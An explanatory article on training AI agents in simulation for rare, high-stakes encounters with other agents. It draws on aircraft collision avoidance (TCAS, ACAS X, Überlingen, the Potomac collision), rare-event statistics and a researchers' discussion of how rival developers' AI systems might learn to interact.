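# Training AI agents in simulation for rare, high-stakes encounters with other agents

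## Why agents need practice for encounters they seldom meet

Training in simulation is a way to prepare AI agents for situations that they will rarely meet but must handle well, and whose outcome also depends on another agent. Engineers write a program that imitates the situation, run the agent through it many thousands of times and let it learn from the results. The method is familiar in aviation and self-driving car development. Since about 2020, some researchers have asked whether it could also prepare advanced AI systems from different developers to deal with each other in a crisis when none of them has been in one before.

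### Two aircraft at one altitude

Early on 10 July 2026, an Iberia Airbus A321XLR bound for Madrid and an Air Europa Boeing 787-9 bound for São Paulo were flying head-on along the same airway off the Canary Islands, both at about 36,000 feet. The Airbus carried 139 people and the Boeing 333, according to Expresso das Ilhas' *Aviões quase colidiram nas Canárias. Um alarme evitou tragédia* (2026), which draws on the Spanish investigators' preliminary report. Following instructions from their onboard collision-avoidance systems, the Iberia crew descended and the Air Europa crew climbed. FlyMag's *Opposite-Direction Conflict at FL360 Triggers Dual TCAS Advisories Over Atlantic* puts the changes at about 500 and 400 feet respectively, after which both flights continued to their destinations.

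It is less clear how close the two aircraft came. A member of the Spanish parliament said they were less than two nautical miles apart when the pilots reacted, which would have left them a few seconds. When FlyMag published its article, the investigators had not released a cause or a closest distance. FlyMag warns against phrases like "near collision" until they do, because aircraft approaching head-on at high speed can trigger the instruction while still well apart.

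AI researchers would call each aircraft, together with its crew and warning system, an agent, meaning a system that observes a situation and chooses actions in it. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions. A counterpart is another agent, human or artificial, that the agent meets and does not control. For the Iberia aircraft, the counterpart is the Boeing. The encounter lasts from the moment the two aircraft become a threat to each other until they are clear, and its outcome depends on what both of them do.

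Suppose the two crews had no instructions and no radio, and each had to choose between climbing and descending. The result scores 0 if they go opposite ways and −1 if they go the same way. If the counterpart climbs with probability p, the agent scores −p on average by climbing and −(1 − p) by descending. It should therefore descend when p is above one half and climb when p is below it. The right choice depends on the counterpart's policy, which determines p, and the agent's own instruments and flying skill are not enough to settle it.

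Airliners' collision-avoidance systems first warn the crews of nearby traffic. If the threat grows, the two systems exchange messages over a data link so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. This works only if both crews follow the instructions, and a pilot who kept to an earlier air traffic clearance could undo it. Most counterparts that an AI agent meets offer no such link, and even in well-regulated airspace a counterpart can do something that nobody planned for. Mint's *Air France and American Airlines planes nearly collide after take-off* reports that on 7 November 2026 an Air France A350 leaving Los Angeles allegedly turned left where its departure procedure called for a straight climb, and came towards an American Airlines A321 that had just left the parallel runway. First accounts gave a vertical separation of about 400 feet, later ones nearer 300. A policy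 that relied on the other aircraft keeping to its published route would have been wrong in this case, although aircraft do so on almost every departure.

### Learning by trial, with few trials to learn from

Reinforcement learning is the usual way for a machine to learn such a policy. The agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. This takes many repetitions. An agent that learned to fly only by flying would get an enormous amount of experience of level cruise and almost none of another aircraft coming head-on, so its policy for head-on encounters would barely change from where it started. The few such encounters it did have might kill people. In the worst recent American case, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in 2025, killing 67 people (Scripps News,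 *FAA investigating close call between flight school plane, JetBlue passenger jet*, 2026).

A simulator removes both obstacles. It is a program that computes how a situation changes after each action, so the agent can collide ten thousand times in an afternoon without hurting anyone. But whoever builds the simulator has to decide how the agent's counterpart behaves. The easiest option is self-play, in which the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The weakness of self-play is that the agent can learn a convention that other agents don't share. In the example of the two aircraft, two copies could learn that the eastbound aircraft always descends and never collide with each other again, but the same policy would fail every time against a counterpart with the reverse convention.

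Engineers can also fine-tune an agent that is already deployed, which means training its existing policy further. This is the obvious way to teach the agent to handle a rare encounter once somebody has noticed that the encounter may happen.

### What the counterpart adds to the problem

The standard mathematical description of such situations is the Markov game. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought it into machine learning as a remedy for what the paper calls a solipsistic view, in which one agent learns and every other agent is a fixed part of the scenery. A more recent paper on language-model agents, *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), sets out the parts compactly:

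- a set of states s, which for the aircraft would hold positions, speeds and altitudes, and a probability distribution over the states in which play begins;
- for each agent, the actions open to it in each state;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the agents together take the actions a in state s;
- for each agent, its own reward, which may depend on what everybody did.

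Each agent j has a policy πⱼ(aⱼ | s), which gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and it tries to maximize its expected return. The return is the sum of its rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Modellers often assume that policies depend only on the present. The Markov policies in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, depend only on the current state and step number. A pilot who has just seen the other aircraft waver would want to use that information, so a modeller of real encounters has to include the recent past in the state or drop the assumption.

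Call the agent 1 and the counterpart 2. If the counterpart's policy never changes, the agent can average over it:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over the counterpart's actions a₂.

When the counterpart's policy π₂ is averaged into the transition probabilities, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, a Markov decision process. Littman wanted to widen this view, which is sound for a counterpart with settled habits if the agent can learn π₂. In a rare encounter it usually cannot. The agent may have seen the counterpart's ordinary behaviour a million times and still have no observations of π₂ in the few states where a mistake is fatal. And if the counterpart is also learning, π₂ changes while the agent is estimating it, so the averaged probabilities describe how the counterpart used to behave.

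The counterpart also changes what counts as a good policy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrations by several agents, explains that in a single-agent problem a policy is optimal if it earns the highest return, whereas agents with separate rewards require the idea of an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. The two aircraft without radio have three equilibria. In the first, the Airbus climbs and the Boeing descends, and in the second they do the reverse. Both are safe. In the third, each crew tosses a fair coin to decide whether to climb or descend. Neither crew can do better by changing its own policy alone, even though both aircraft go the same way half the time.

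So an agent can play its part in one equilibrium perfectly and meet a counterpart that is playing its part in another. Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) that the game between AI systems with different owners will have many equilibria, so rivals' agents may clash even when each is well trained.

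How bad a mismatch can get depends on the agents' goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ. Two airliners can only miscoordinate, since neither gains from a collision. Littman's paper dealt with the opposite extreme, two agents with directly opposed goals, and demonstrated its algorithm on a game in which the best policy is to randomise. Many encounters fall between these extremes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a car trying to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second driver would gladly make room, but only if the first car will move on and not stay in the lane. Both gain if it moves on, but the first car has a reason to break its promise to do so, and the second driver knows this.

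### Clifton's question

In December 2020, the month in which Dafoe and colleagues circulated their paper, Clifton put a question to other researchers online: how would AI systems from different developers learn to interact? Clifton thought that the answer would matter for whether systems deployed by actors with different goals managed to avoid conflict, and had seen little discussion of it. The question came with four possible answers. Developers might train their systems

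- against copies of the other developers' agents, perhaps with some means of masking private information;
- together with those agents, in a simulator to which every developer has access;
- against copies of themselves;
- against a range of counterpart policies that engineers had designed to have certain properties, though Clifton left open which properties those should be.

Only the first two need rivals to work together, but the other two use a counterpart that may not resemble the one the system eventually meets.

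Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, doubted the premise. Kokotajlo guessed that training a system before deploying it would at some point give way to continual learning on the job. In that case, powerful systems under different owners would learn directly from each other, perhaps after an early period of training against copies of themselves. Kokotajlo thought the first option on the list was unlikely unless people pushed hard for it, because developers would closely guard the code of such agents.

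Clifton granted much of this but asked about high-stakes situations that agents would rarely encounter. Agents that learn on the job may get no practice at handling a crisis between two companies' systems before one happens. Clifton suggested that the people overseeing the systems could coordinate after deployment and fine-tune them together in simulations of such encounters, but was unsure how plausible this was. Kokotajlo agreed that it could be done but did not expect it to happen without special effort, since rivals distrust each other, would probably distrust such a proposal because it came from a rival, and might not be worried about the problem in the first place.

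Another commenter questioned whether simulators were needed at all. Some very capable systems, such as algorithms that trade shares or choose what appears in a social media feed, might learn only from real-world data. Their developers would not have to decide how to represent other agents, because the systems would encounter real ones in the market or on the platform. If developers did use simulation, the commenter thought self-play was by far the most likely choice, and pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2.

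Clifton answered that data about the counterparts will be sparse. Early on, other laboratories' systems will be new, with hardly any record of their behavior. Later, if the systems keep improving quickly, the record will describe versions no longer in use. Even where data is plentiful, developers may have strategic reasons to keep their systems from becoming so predictable that a rival could learn their behavior from observation. Training would then require some mixture of real data, simulation and game-theoretic models. The commenter still made the narrower point that in trading and social media, developers have a strong commercial incentive to learn from the real environment and a limited ability to simulate it.

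Both can be right, because they are describing different situations that the same system faces. A trading agent has millions of ordinary transactions to learn from but very few market crashes, and the other agents in the next crash may well be newer than all of its data. Kokotajlo's objection about trust is harder to answer. Better simulators don't address it, because it concerns whether competitors would agree to use one.

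More than four years later, Hammond, Clifton and colleagues still found that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation, although the systems would soon be interacting with each other. By then, groups of AI agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle. They called for more open-ended simulations of many agents, and for studies of how well such simulations match deployment.

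Training an agent this way starts with defining the encounter and measuring how rare it is. The next steps are to model the other agents and to make the rare event frequent in simulation, since a faithful simulator would produce it as seldom as the world does. The agent then has to train on those events without losing its ordinary good behaviour, and somebody has to check that what it learned holds outside the simulator. Systems already in service need retraining as new encounters come to light. Aircraft collision avoidance is the field where one can follow this work from beginning to end. For language-model agents, the encounters are crises and negotiations, where it is much harder to say what a realistic counterpart would do. Training together with rivals' systems also brings back the question of trust that Kokotajlo raised. How far the evidence supports this approach depends on how well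 each step has worked where people have tried it.

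## Defining the encounter and measuring how rare it is

Training an agent for a rare encounter starts with deciding which events count. For two aircraft, the obvious choice is a collision, which clearly matters and is easy to identify, but there are hardly any to study. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly some 75 million hours a year, so that is one collision in almost nine years. Engineers therefore widen the definition to include near misses, and the definition they choose affects everything they measure afterwards.

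### Distance and time

Aviation usually defines a dangerous encounter by distance. A near mid-air collision is an event in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues point out that this definition is convenient for simulation because the program can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. They trace the two thresholds to the typical size of crewed aircraft. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) instead attributes them to a study group set up by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which derived them in 1969 from pilots' estimates of distance in about 4,500 near misses. Whichever account is right, the thresholds fit small drones badly, because a drone with a one-metre wingspan could pass another at a hundred times its own width and the event would still count as a near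 mid-air collision.

Distance also leaves out how fast the gap is closing. Two airliners two nautical miles apart have eight seconds left if they are flying head-on with a closing speed of 900 knots, but may never meet if they are flying side by side. Road safety researchers therefore often use time to collision, which *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) defines as the time until two road users collide if neither changes its movement. A car 30 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of three seconds. Where paths cross, researchers can instead use post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the crossing zone and the other entering it. Post-encroachment time describes what happened, whereas time to collision is a forecast based on the crude assumption that the counterpart won't react.

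Some definitions mix the two. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) defines "loss of well clear", the point at which two aircraft en route are too close, by three conditions. They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, are within 450 feet vertically, and have roughly 35 seconds or less before they pass. Two aircraft can meet all three conditions and still pass more than half a mile apart.

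### What a looser definition measures

The airspace around Washington's National Airport, where the Army helicopter and the regional jet collided in January 2025, is an unusually well-documented case. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a year later. It includes a count of how often airliners and helicopters came close there between October 2021 and December 2024:

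- within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 15,214 times;
- within 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically, 210 times;
- within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, 85 times.

The collision came the following month. The widest definition yields 15,214 events, about 180 times as many as the narrowest and enough to compare runways or hours of the day. But controllers there often relied on pilots to keep apart by sight, and the radar data used for the counts don't show when they did. Many of the events may have been helicopters and arriving airliners passing each other as intended, in which case the count partly measures how much air traffic there was along the river.

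Another proxy for collision risk, the rate of alerts from collision-avoidance systems, was misleading. Near the airport, these systems instructed crews to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against 21.7 nationally, so the airport looked safer than average. But the systems don't give these instructions below 900 feet, and helicopters on the river had to stay far lower than that. Analysts who relied on the alerts noticed some risk near two bridges farther out, but not close to the airport.

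Jana Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data, told the board that close encounters had no standard definition and that early and later estimates had conflicted (Price, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, 2026). In a February 2026 letter, the NTSB asked the FAA to create an objective definition and a public database to go with it.

Roads offer far more data but present the same difficulty. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, as recorded by cars using Google's navigation software, with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after allowing for the type of road, ramps and number of lanes. But the regression coefficient linking the two was 0.23 in Virginia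 and 0.02 in California. Hard braking can therefore help identify dangerous roads within a state, but using the Virginia relationship to predict Californian crashes would produce large errors.

*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about time to collision. Researchers don't agree on a threshold for danger, and many events with a time to collision under 1.5 seconds end safely. The paper argues that such measures rank events by severity fairly reliably but do not give the absolute risk of a crash.

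Analysts can use extreme value theory to estimate how often crashes happen from data on near misses. They fit a curve to the most extreme near misses, such as those with the shortest times to collision, and extend it to a time of zero, which is a crash. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews several studies that do this, including one covering six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Li, Cao and colleagues object that the result depends on assumptions about the shape of the curve that are hard to check. This objection is especially strong for encounters, because people brake, swerve or freeze in the last second, and their behaviour a second earlier may not predict which they will do.

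A cruder conversion in aviation is to multiply the number of near mid-air collisions by the probability that one of them is an actual collision. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that this probability is below 0.1. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023), a study of urban air taxis, uses about 0.005. For a thousand simulated near misses, the first figure gives fewer than 100 collisions and the second gives about five.

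### How many trials it takes

Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the event doesn't occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on p is the largest value that leaves at least a 5% chance of that result. This bound solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large n it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The world's jets would have to fly three times 650 million hours without a collision to confirm a rate of one collision in 650 million flight hours. That would take 26 years at present traffic. Even this is optimistic, because if the true rate were exactly one in 650 million, we would expect three collisions in that time and have only a 5% chance of seeing none. The Potomac accident ended nine years without a mid-air collision involving a jet airliner anywhere. Nine years at today's traffic is 675 million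 hours, which by the same rule excludes only rates above one in 225 million.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have recorded the event. The Army's database held no near misses around National Airport before the accident, but pilots, controllers and radar had recorded many, so it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from the database that near misses were rare.

Driverless taxis show how the choice of event changes the sample size. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta without a crash that killed or seriously injured anyone. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance. The upper bound from Waymo's record is 0.56 such crashes per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark of 0.23, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of recording none. For crashes with any reported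 injury, Waymo's published rates imply five, against roughly 35 for human drivers, a statistically significant difference. Over all 220 million miles in five areas, the company's cars had 94% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark. That is clear evidence about the fleet as a whole, but applying it to Atlanta requires assuming that Atlanta is like the other areas.

Estimating a probability takes more trials than bounding it. If an event has probability p, the expected count in n trials is np, and chance makes the count vary by about √(np), so the relative error is about 1/√(np). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 events, or 100/p trials. For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million trials, or nearly four times as many if the estimate should fall within 10% of the truth 95 times in 100. Katz and colleagues say engineers must simulate billions of encounters when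 a near mid-air collision has a probability of one in a billion. Estimating that probability with a 10% error would take 100 billion trials by plain sampling. Importance sampling, which draws rare events more often than they occur and weights the results to correct for this, can reduce the number of trials needed.

### The curse of rarity

Rare events are also hard to learn from. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), explain why in terms of how a neural network trains. At each step, the training program draws a batch of n samples. For each sample i, it computes a gradient Yᵢ, the direction to change the network's parameters to improve its score on that sample. It then moves the parameters along the average gradient, (1/n) Σ Yᵢ.

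Suppose that one sample in 10,000 is informative about the dangerous event and that a batch has 1,000 samples. The chance that a batch contains no informative sample is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The network learns nothing about the danger from those batches, and the ordinary samples add only noise in that respect. Each of the remaining batches usually contains a single informative sample, which has ten times its long-run weight and makes the training step much too large. The average step is right only over very many batches.

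Liu and Feng turn this into a theorem. Let B be the set of critical samples, P(B) their probability, and r = −log₁₀ P(B) their rarity. Assume that the gradients of ordinary samples cancel out on average. The program can then replace those gradients with zero and still get the right answer on average. If, in addition, the squared size of a gradient is unrelated to whether its sample is critical, then

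Var(estimate from all samples) ≥ 10ʳ · Var(estimate with ordinary samples set to zero).

In the example, r is 4, so the ordinary samples inflate the variance by a factor of at least 10,000. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity. Because r is a logarithm, exponential growth in r means that the inflation is proportional to 1/P(B), so it is ten times larger for an event that is ten times rarer.

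The assumptions are idealized. They fit Liu and Feng's own example, a simulation that trains surrounding cars to endanger a vehicle under test, because those cars learn nothing from a quiet stretch of road. An agent that is learning to drive needs the quiet stretches too, to learn to keep its lane, so their gradients do not cancel. Liu and Feng say that the variance still rises steeply when the conditions hold only roughly. But removing the ordinary samples would leave 90% of the batches in the example with a gradient of zero, and somebody would still have to find or generate more dangerous events.

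They would also have to decide which samples belong in B, which again depends on how the encounter is defined. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, says that crashes alone are not enough because the agent also needs near misses that ended well. Not every moment before a crash belongs in B, since much of the approach may be ordinary driving. The problem also gets worse as the agent becomes safer, because it produces fewer failures to learn from.

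The 2024 commentary proposes three approaches, which developers can combine:

- **Use more rare-event data, and use it better.** Developers can train only on the critical samples, collect more of them from the road or generate them. In earlier work, Liu, Feng and colleagues found that training on critical moments alone greatly reduced the variance when the task was to test a vehicle's safety. They add that there is still little theory to say which data to keep.
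- **Make the model generalise and reason better.** People learn to drive in less than a hundred hours and handle many dangers they never practised. Liu and Feng hope that large language models and models that combine vision with language can bring some of this ability to cars, although such models sometimes make things up.
- **Make dangerous events happen less often.** A car can drive defensively within limits that engineers have proved safe for a simplified model of traffic, or receive data from roadside sensors. The extra data can also make decisions worse, because it takes time to arrive and complicates the task.

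Aviation has long relied on the last of these. For example, eastbound and westbound flights keep to different altitudes, and the collision-avoidance system acts only when such measures have failed. These measures save lives, but they leave the system's designers fewer real encounters to learn from.

### Recorded, composable and unprecedented events

Engineers can estimate a base rate for rare encounters that have been recorded, provided they choose the right population. For example, Katz and colleagues put mid-air collisions among small private and other non-airline aircraft in the United States at about one per 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jets. Engineers can then make the recorded encounters more frequent in training and correct for the increase.

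Other encounters are new combinations of events that have each happened before. Much of what made up the Potomac collision was already in the data. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to one of the runways. Of 523 helicopter flights along that stretch in 13 months, 260 broke the altitude limit at least once. Someone could have combined these two facts to simulate the collision before it happened.

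The hard part is estimating how often the conditions that define an encounter coincide. Suppose a road is slippery and visibility is poor for one hour in a hundred each. They coincide in one hour in 10,000 if they are independent, but could coincide in one hour in a hundred if the same storms cause both. Li, Cao and colleagues complain that simulators almost always vary such conditions independently, and so get the frequency of the deadliest combinations wrong.

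A simulator can also combine known parts into an encounter that could not occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for the likeliest failures of ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system. In one, two aircraft start out heading away from each other while turning towards each other, then tighten their turns and nearly collide 40 seconds into the encounter. The turns are ordinary, but it is unclear how the aircraft could have got into their starting positions. Time spent training an agent on such a case may be wasted.

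An event with no precedent has no base rate. Katz and colleagues say that when a new type of aircraft enters service, its designers may have to rely on expert judgement about how it will behave near others. The crisis between two companies' AI systems that Clifton asked about is a harder case. If the systems stayed the same, a long period without a crisis would put an upper bound on how often crises arise, but not on how often they end badly. With no crises to observe, the probability of a bad ending could be anything from 0 to 1. Engineers can still invent several plausible counterparts and test the agent against each, but how much weight to give each one is a matter of judgement that more simulation runs will not settle.

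## A complete example from aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems designed to replace TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which gave the two crews off the Canary Islands their instructions. Engineers wrote TCAS as a long list of rules, but they computed the core of ACAS X from a mathematical model of encounters. Much of the design and testing is public, so readers can follow the work from radar data to cockpit and compare the result with TCAS.

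### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

Two mid-air collisions over California, at San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986, killed 226 people and led Congress to require TCAS on large aircraft. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how TCAS's rules work. TCAS extends both aircraft's paths in straight lines to estimate when and how closely they will pass. If they will pass too soon and too close, it calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would take the aircraft, assuming the pilot reacts after exactly five seconds. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation, then the mildest instruction in that direction that leaves enough.

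Engineers score such a system by its risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk about 8-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.125) when one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both have it and both crews comply.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft with working TCAS units, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter, collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft went down. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting this and reversing its instruction to the crew that was complying. In a similar incident the year before, two Japan Airlines jets carrying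 677 people missed each other by metres over Shizuoka after one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, according to FlightGlobal.

The engineers responded with version 7.1, which changed the rules for reversing an instruction. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated it in 500,000 simulated encounters and found that it lowered the overall risk, in some cases substantially. When both crews complied, the risk ratio fell only from 1.61% to 1.59%, as expected, because the change was meant for encounters in which a crew doesn't comply.

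Needless alerts were a second problem. In more than four years of American monitoring, about half of all TCAS instructions went to aircraft flying by sight and keeping a normal 500 feet apart vertically. Designers struggled to remove these alerts without making the system less safe, because changing one rule could affect the others in ways that were hard to predict.

### Modelling the traffic

The encounter model behind the American tests of ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues describe how engineers build such a model by searching the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close, recording variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate for each pair, and fitting a joint probability distribution to them. The distribution has to be joint because the variables depend on each other. Aircraft fly faster at higher altitudes,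 for example, so a model that drew speed and altitude separately would produce many flights that never happen.

The engineers represent these dependencies with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. One network describes how encounters begin. Another, called a dynamic Bayesian network, describes how the variables at one moment affect their values at the next. To generate an encounter, a program draws a starting situation from the first network, then uses the second to advance it step by step.

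When both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, a controller may be steering one around the other, so their movements are related and the program samples their paths jointly. For aircraft that fly by sight without a controller, it samples each path separately and combines them.

Real tracks can also contain the effects of TCAS, the system that a new one is meant to replace. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes a European model built from over 12 million flight hours of radar data. Where the data showed that TCAS had issued an instruction, the engineers removed its effect from the aircraft's path. Otherwise the model would have contained encounters that TCAS had already partly resolved.

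### The decision problem

The model used to compute the ACAS X policy is much simpler than the encounter model used to test it. It is a Markov decision process, the single-agent problem that results from averaging over the counterpart's behaviour. The version that gives vertical instructions describes an encounter by five variables:

- the altitude difference between the aircraft;
- the agent's own vertical rate;
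- the counterpart's vertical rate;
- the previous instruction and the state of the pilot's response to it;
- the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

The last variable replaces all the information about the aircraft's horizontal positions and speeds, which greatly reduces the number of states. This is possible because the instructions only affect vertical movement. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) gives the grid for a prototype: 31 altitude differences, 25 vertical rates for each aircraft, 19 instruction states and 41 times, which multiply to about 15 million states.

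In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, by amounts that follow a bell curve centred on zero. The pilot's delay in responding to an instruction is also random. A pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of doing so in each second (a geometric distribution), so the program need not track how long the pilot has already taken. In the prototype, the delay averages five seconds for a first instruction and three for later ones.

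The designers then assigned a penalty to each outcome. In the prototype, the penalty is 1 for a near mid-air collision, 0.0025 for an alert, 0.008 for a reversal and 0.009 for a demand for a steeper climb or descent. A near mid-air collision is as bad as 400 alerts. Ignoring the other penalties, alerting a crew is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than a quarter of a percentage point. The designers adjusted the penalties over several rounds of testing.

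### Working backwards on a small grid

The best action now depends on what will happen later, so the calculation starts at the end. Let Jₖ(s) be the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps left. Then

Jₖ(s) = minimum over actions a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Jₖ₋₁(s′)],

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of the action, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This method is called dynamic programming.

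In a tiny version of the problem, altitude comes in whole levels, and the aircraft collide if they are on the same level when time runs out. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.04 for each step on which it gives an instruction to climb or descend. If it waits, its altitude relative to the other aircraft stays the same with probability 0.5 and rises or falls by one level with probability 0.25 each. An instruction to climb shifts all three outcomes up by one level, so the aircraft rises one level with probability 0.5, and two levels or none with probability 0.25 each. An instruction to descend shifts them down by one level instead.

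Suppose the aircraft are level with one step left. Waiting has an expected penalty of 0.5, the probability of a collision. Climbing and descending each have an expected penalty of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, so either is better than waiting. If the aircraft is one level above its counterpart, waiting has an expected penalty of 0.25, but climbing has a penalty of only 0.04 because it rules out a collision. If it is two levels above, waiting has no penalty.

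These results become the costs of arriving in each position with one step left. With two steps left and the aircraft level, waiting costs

0.5 × 0.29 + 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.165,

while climbing costs

0.04 + 0.25 × 0.29 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.1325.

Repeating this for each position, and then for three steps, gives the whole policy:

| Agent's position | 3 steps left | 2 steps left | 1 step left |
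|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels above | Wait, 0.0175 | Wait, 0.01 | Wait, 0 |
| One level above | Climb, 0.0575 | Climb, 0.05 | Climb, 0.04 |
| Same level | Wait, 0.0913 | Climb or descend, 0.1325 | Climb or descend, 0.29 |
| One level below | Descend, 0.0575 | Descend, 0.05 | Descend, 0.04 |
| Two levels below | Wait, 0.0175 | Wait, 0.01 | Wait, 0 |

With three steps left, the agent should climb if it is one level above the counterpart, but wait if both are at the same level. Half the time, random drift will take it above or below the counterpart in the next step, and it will then be clear which way to go. Kochenderfer and colleagues report the same pattern in a simplified version of the ACAS X problem, where it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. The TCAS rules contain no such delay.

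The full calculation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer in 2012. It covers more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, but it does not list them, because each state's cost summarises everything that can follow from it. It also avoids the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng describe, because the program draws no random samples and computes the states just before a collision as thoroughly as uneventful ones. Rarity becomes a problem again only when engineers test the finished policy in simulated encounters.

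In flight, ACAS X consults its table once a second. Because its sensors are imperfect, it keeps a set of possible states, each with a weight, and calculates the weighted average of each action's cost across them. It then adds costs for factors the table leaves out, such as height above the ground or a message from the other aircraft, and chooses the action with the lowest total.

### Choosing opposite directions

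The table treats the other aircraft as having no collision avoidance. Asmar and Kochenderfer explain that planning for both aircraft together had helped little in earlier work, and that more realistic versions of the joint problem are generally too hard to compute. The designers therefore kept the single-agent table and added the coordination rule that TCAS already used.

Every aircraft with the necessary transponder has a unique 24-bit address. Katz and colleagues describe the aircraft with the lower address as the leader, which chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". Asmar and Kochenderfer add that in practice, whichever aircraft chooses first usually keeps its choice. But if both choose at once and their choices clash, the aircraft with the higher address has to reverse. The system on the receiving aircraft puts a prohibitive penalty on every instruction that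 would conflict with the message, and picks the best of the others.

For the two aircraft without radio, climbing and descending in either combination was a safe equilibrium, and the difficulty was agreeing on one. An arbitrary number solves that problem as long as everybody uses the same rule. Asmar and Kochenderfer measured the benefit in 500,000 simulated encounters, each run twice so that each aircraft had the lower address once:

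| Systems and coordination | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Two ACAS X aircraft, no coordination | 0.0492 |
| Two ACAS X aircraft, higher address gives way | 0.0107 |
| The same, but a later choice must fit an earlier one | 0.0059 |
| Two ACAS X aircraft, all refinements | 0.0033 |
| Two TCAS aircraft | 0.0088 |

Coordination reduced the risk 15-fold without any change to the table. The researchers also tested cross-play, in which agents developed separately encounter each other, by pairing an ACAS X aircraft with a TCAS one. The risk ratio was 0.0029 or 0.0037, depending on which aircraft had the lower address. Both are well below the ratio for two TCAS aircraft, so an airline could install ACAS X without waiting for other airlines.

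One of the refinements is directly relevant to Überlingen. The aircraft with the lower address may not reverse its instruction for ten seconds after receiving a conflicting message from an aircraft within 200 feet vertically. This gives its sensors time to detect that the other aircraft is complying. Adding the ban cut the risk ratio from 0.0059 to 0.0033 when both crews complied. But when the crew with the higher address ignored its instructions, the ban raised the risk ratio from 0.0249 to 0.0289, because reversing is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision.

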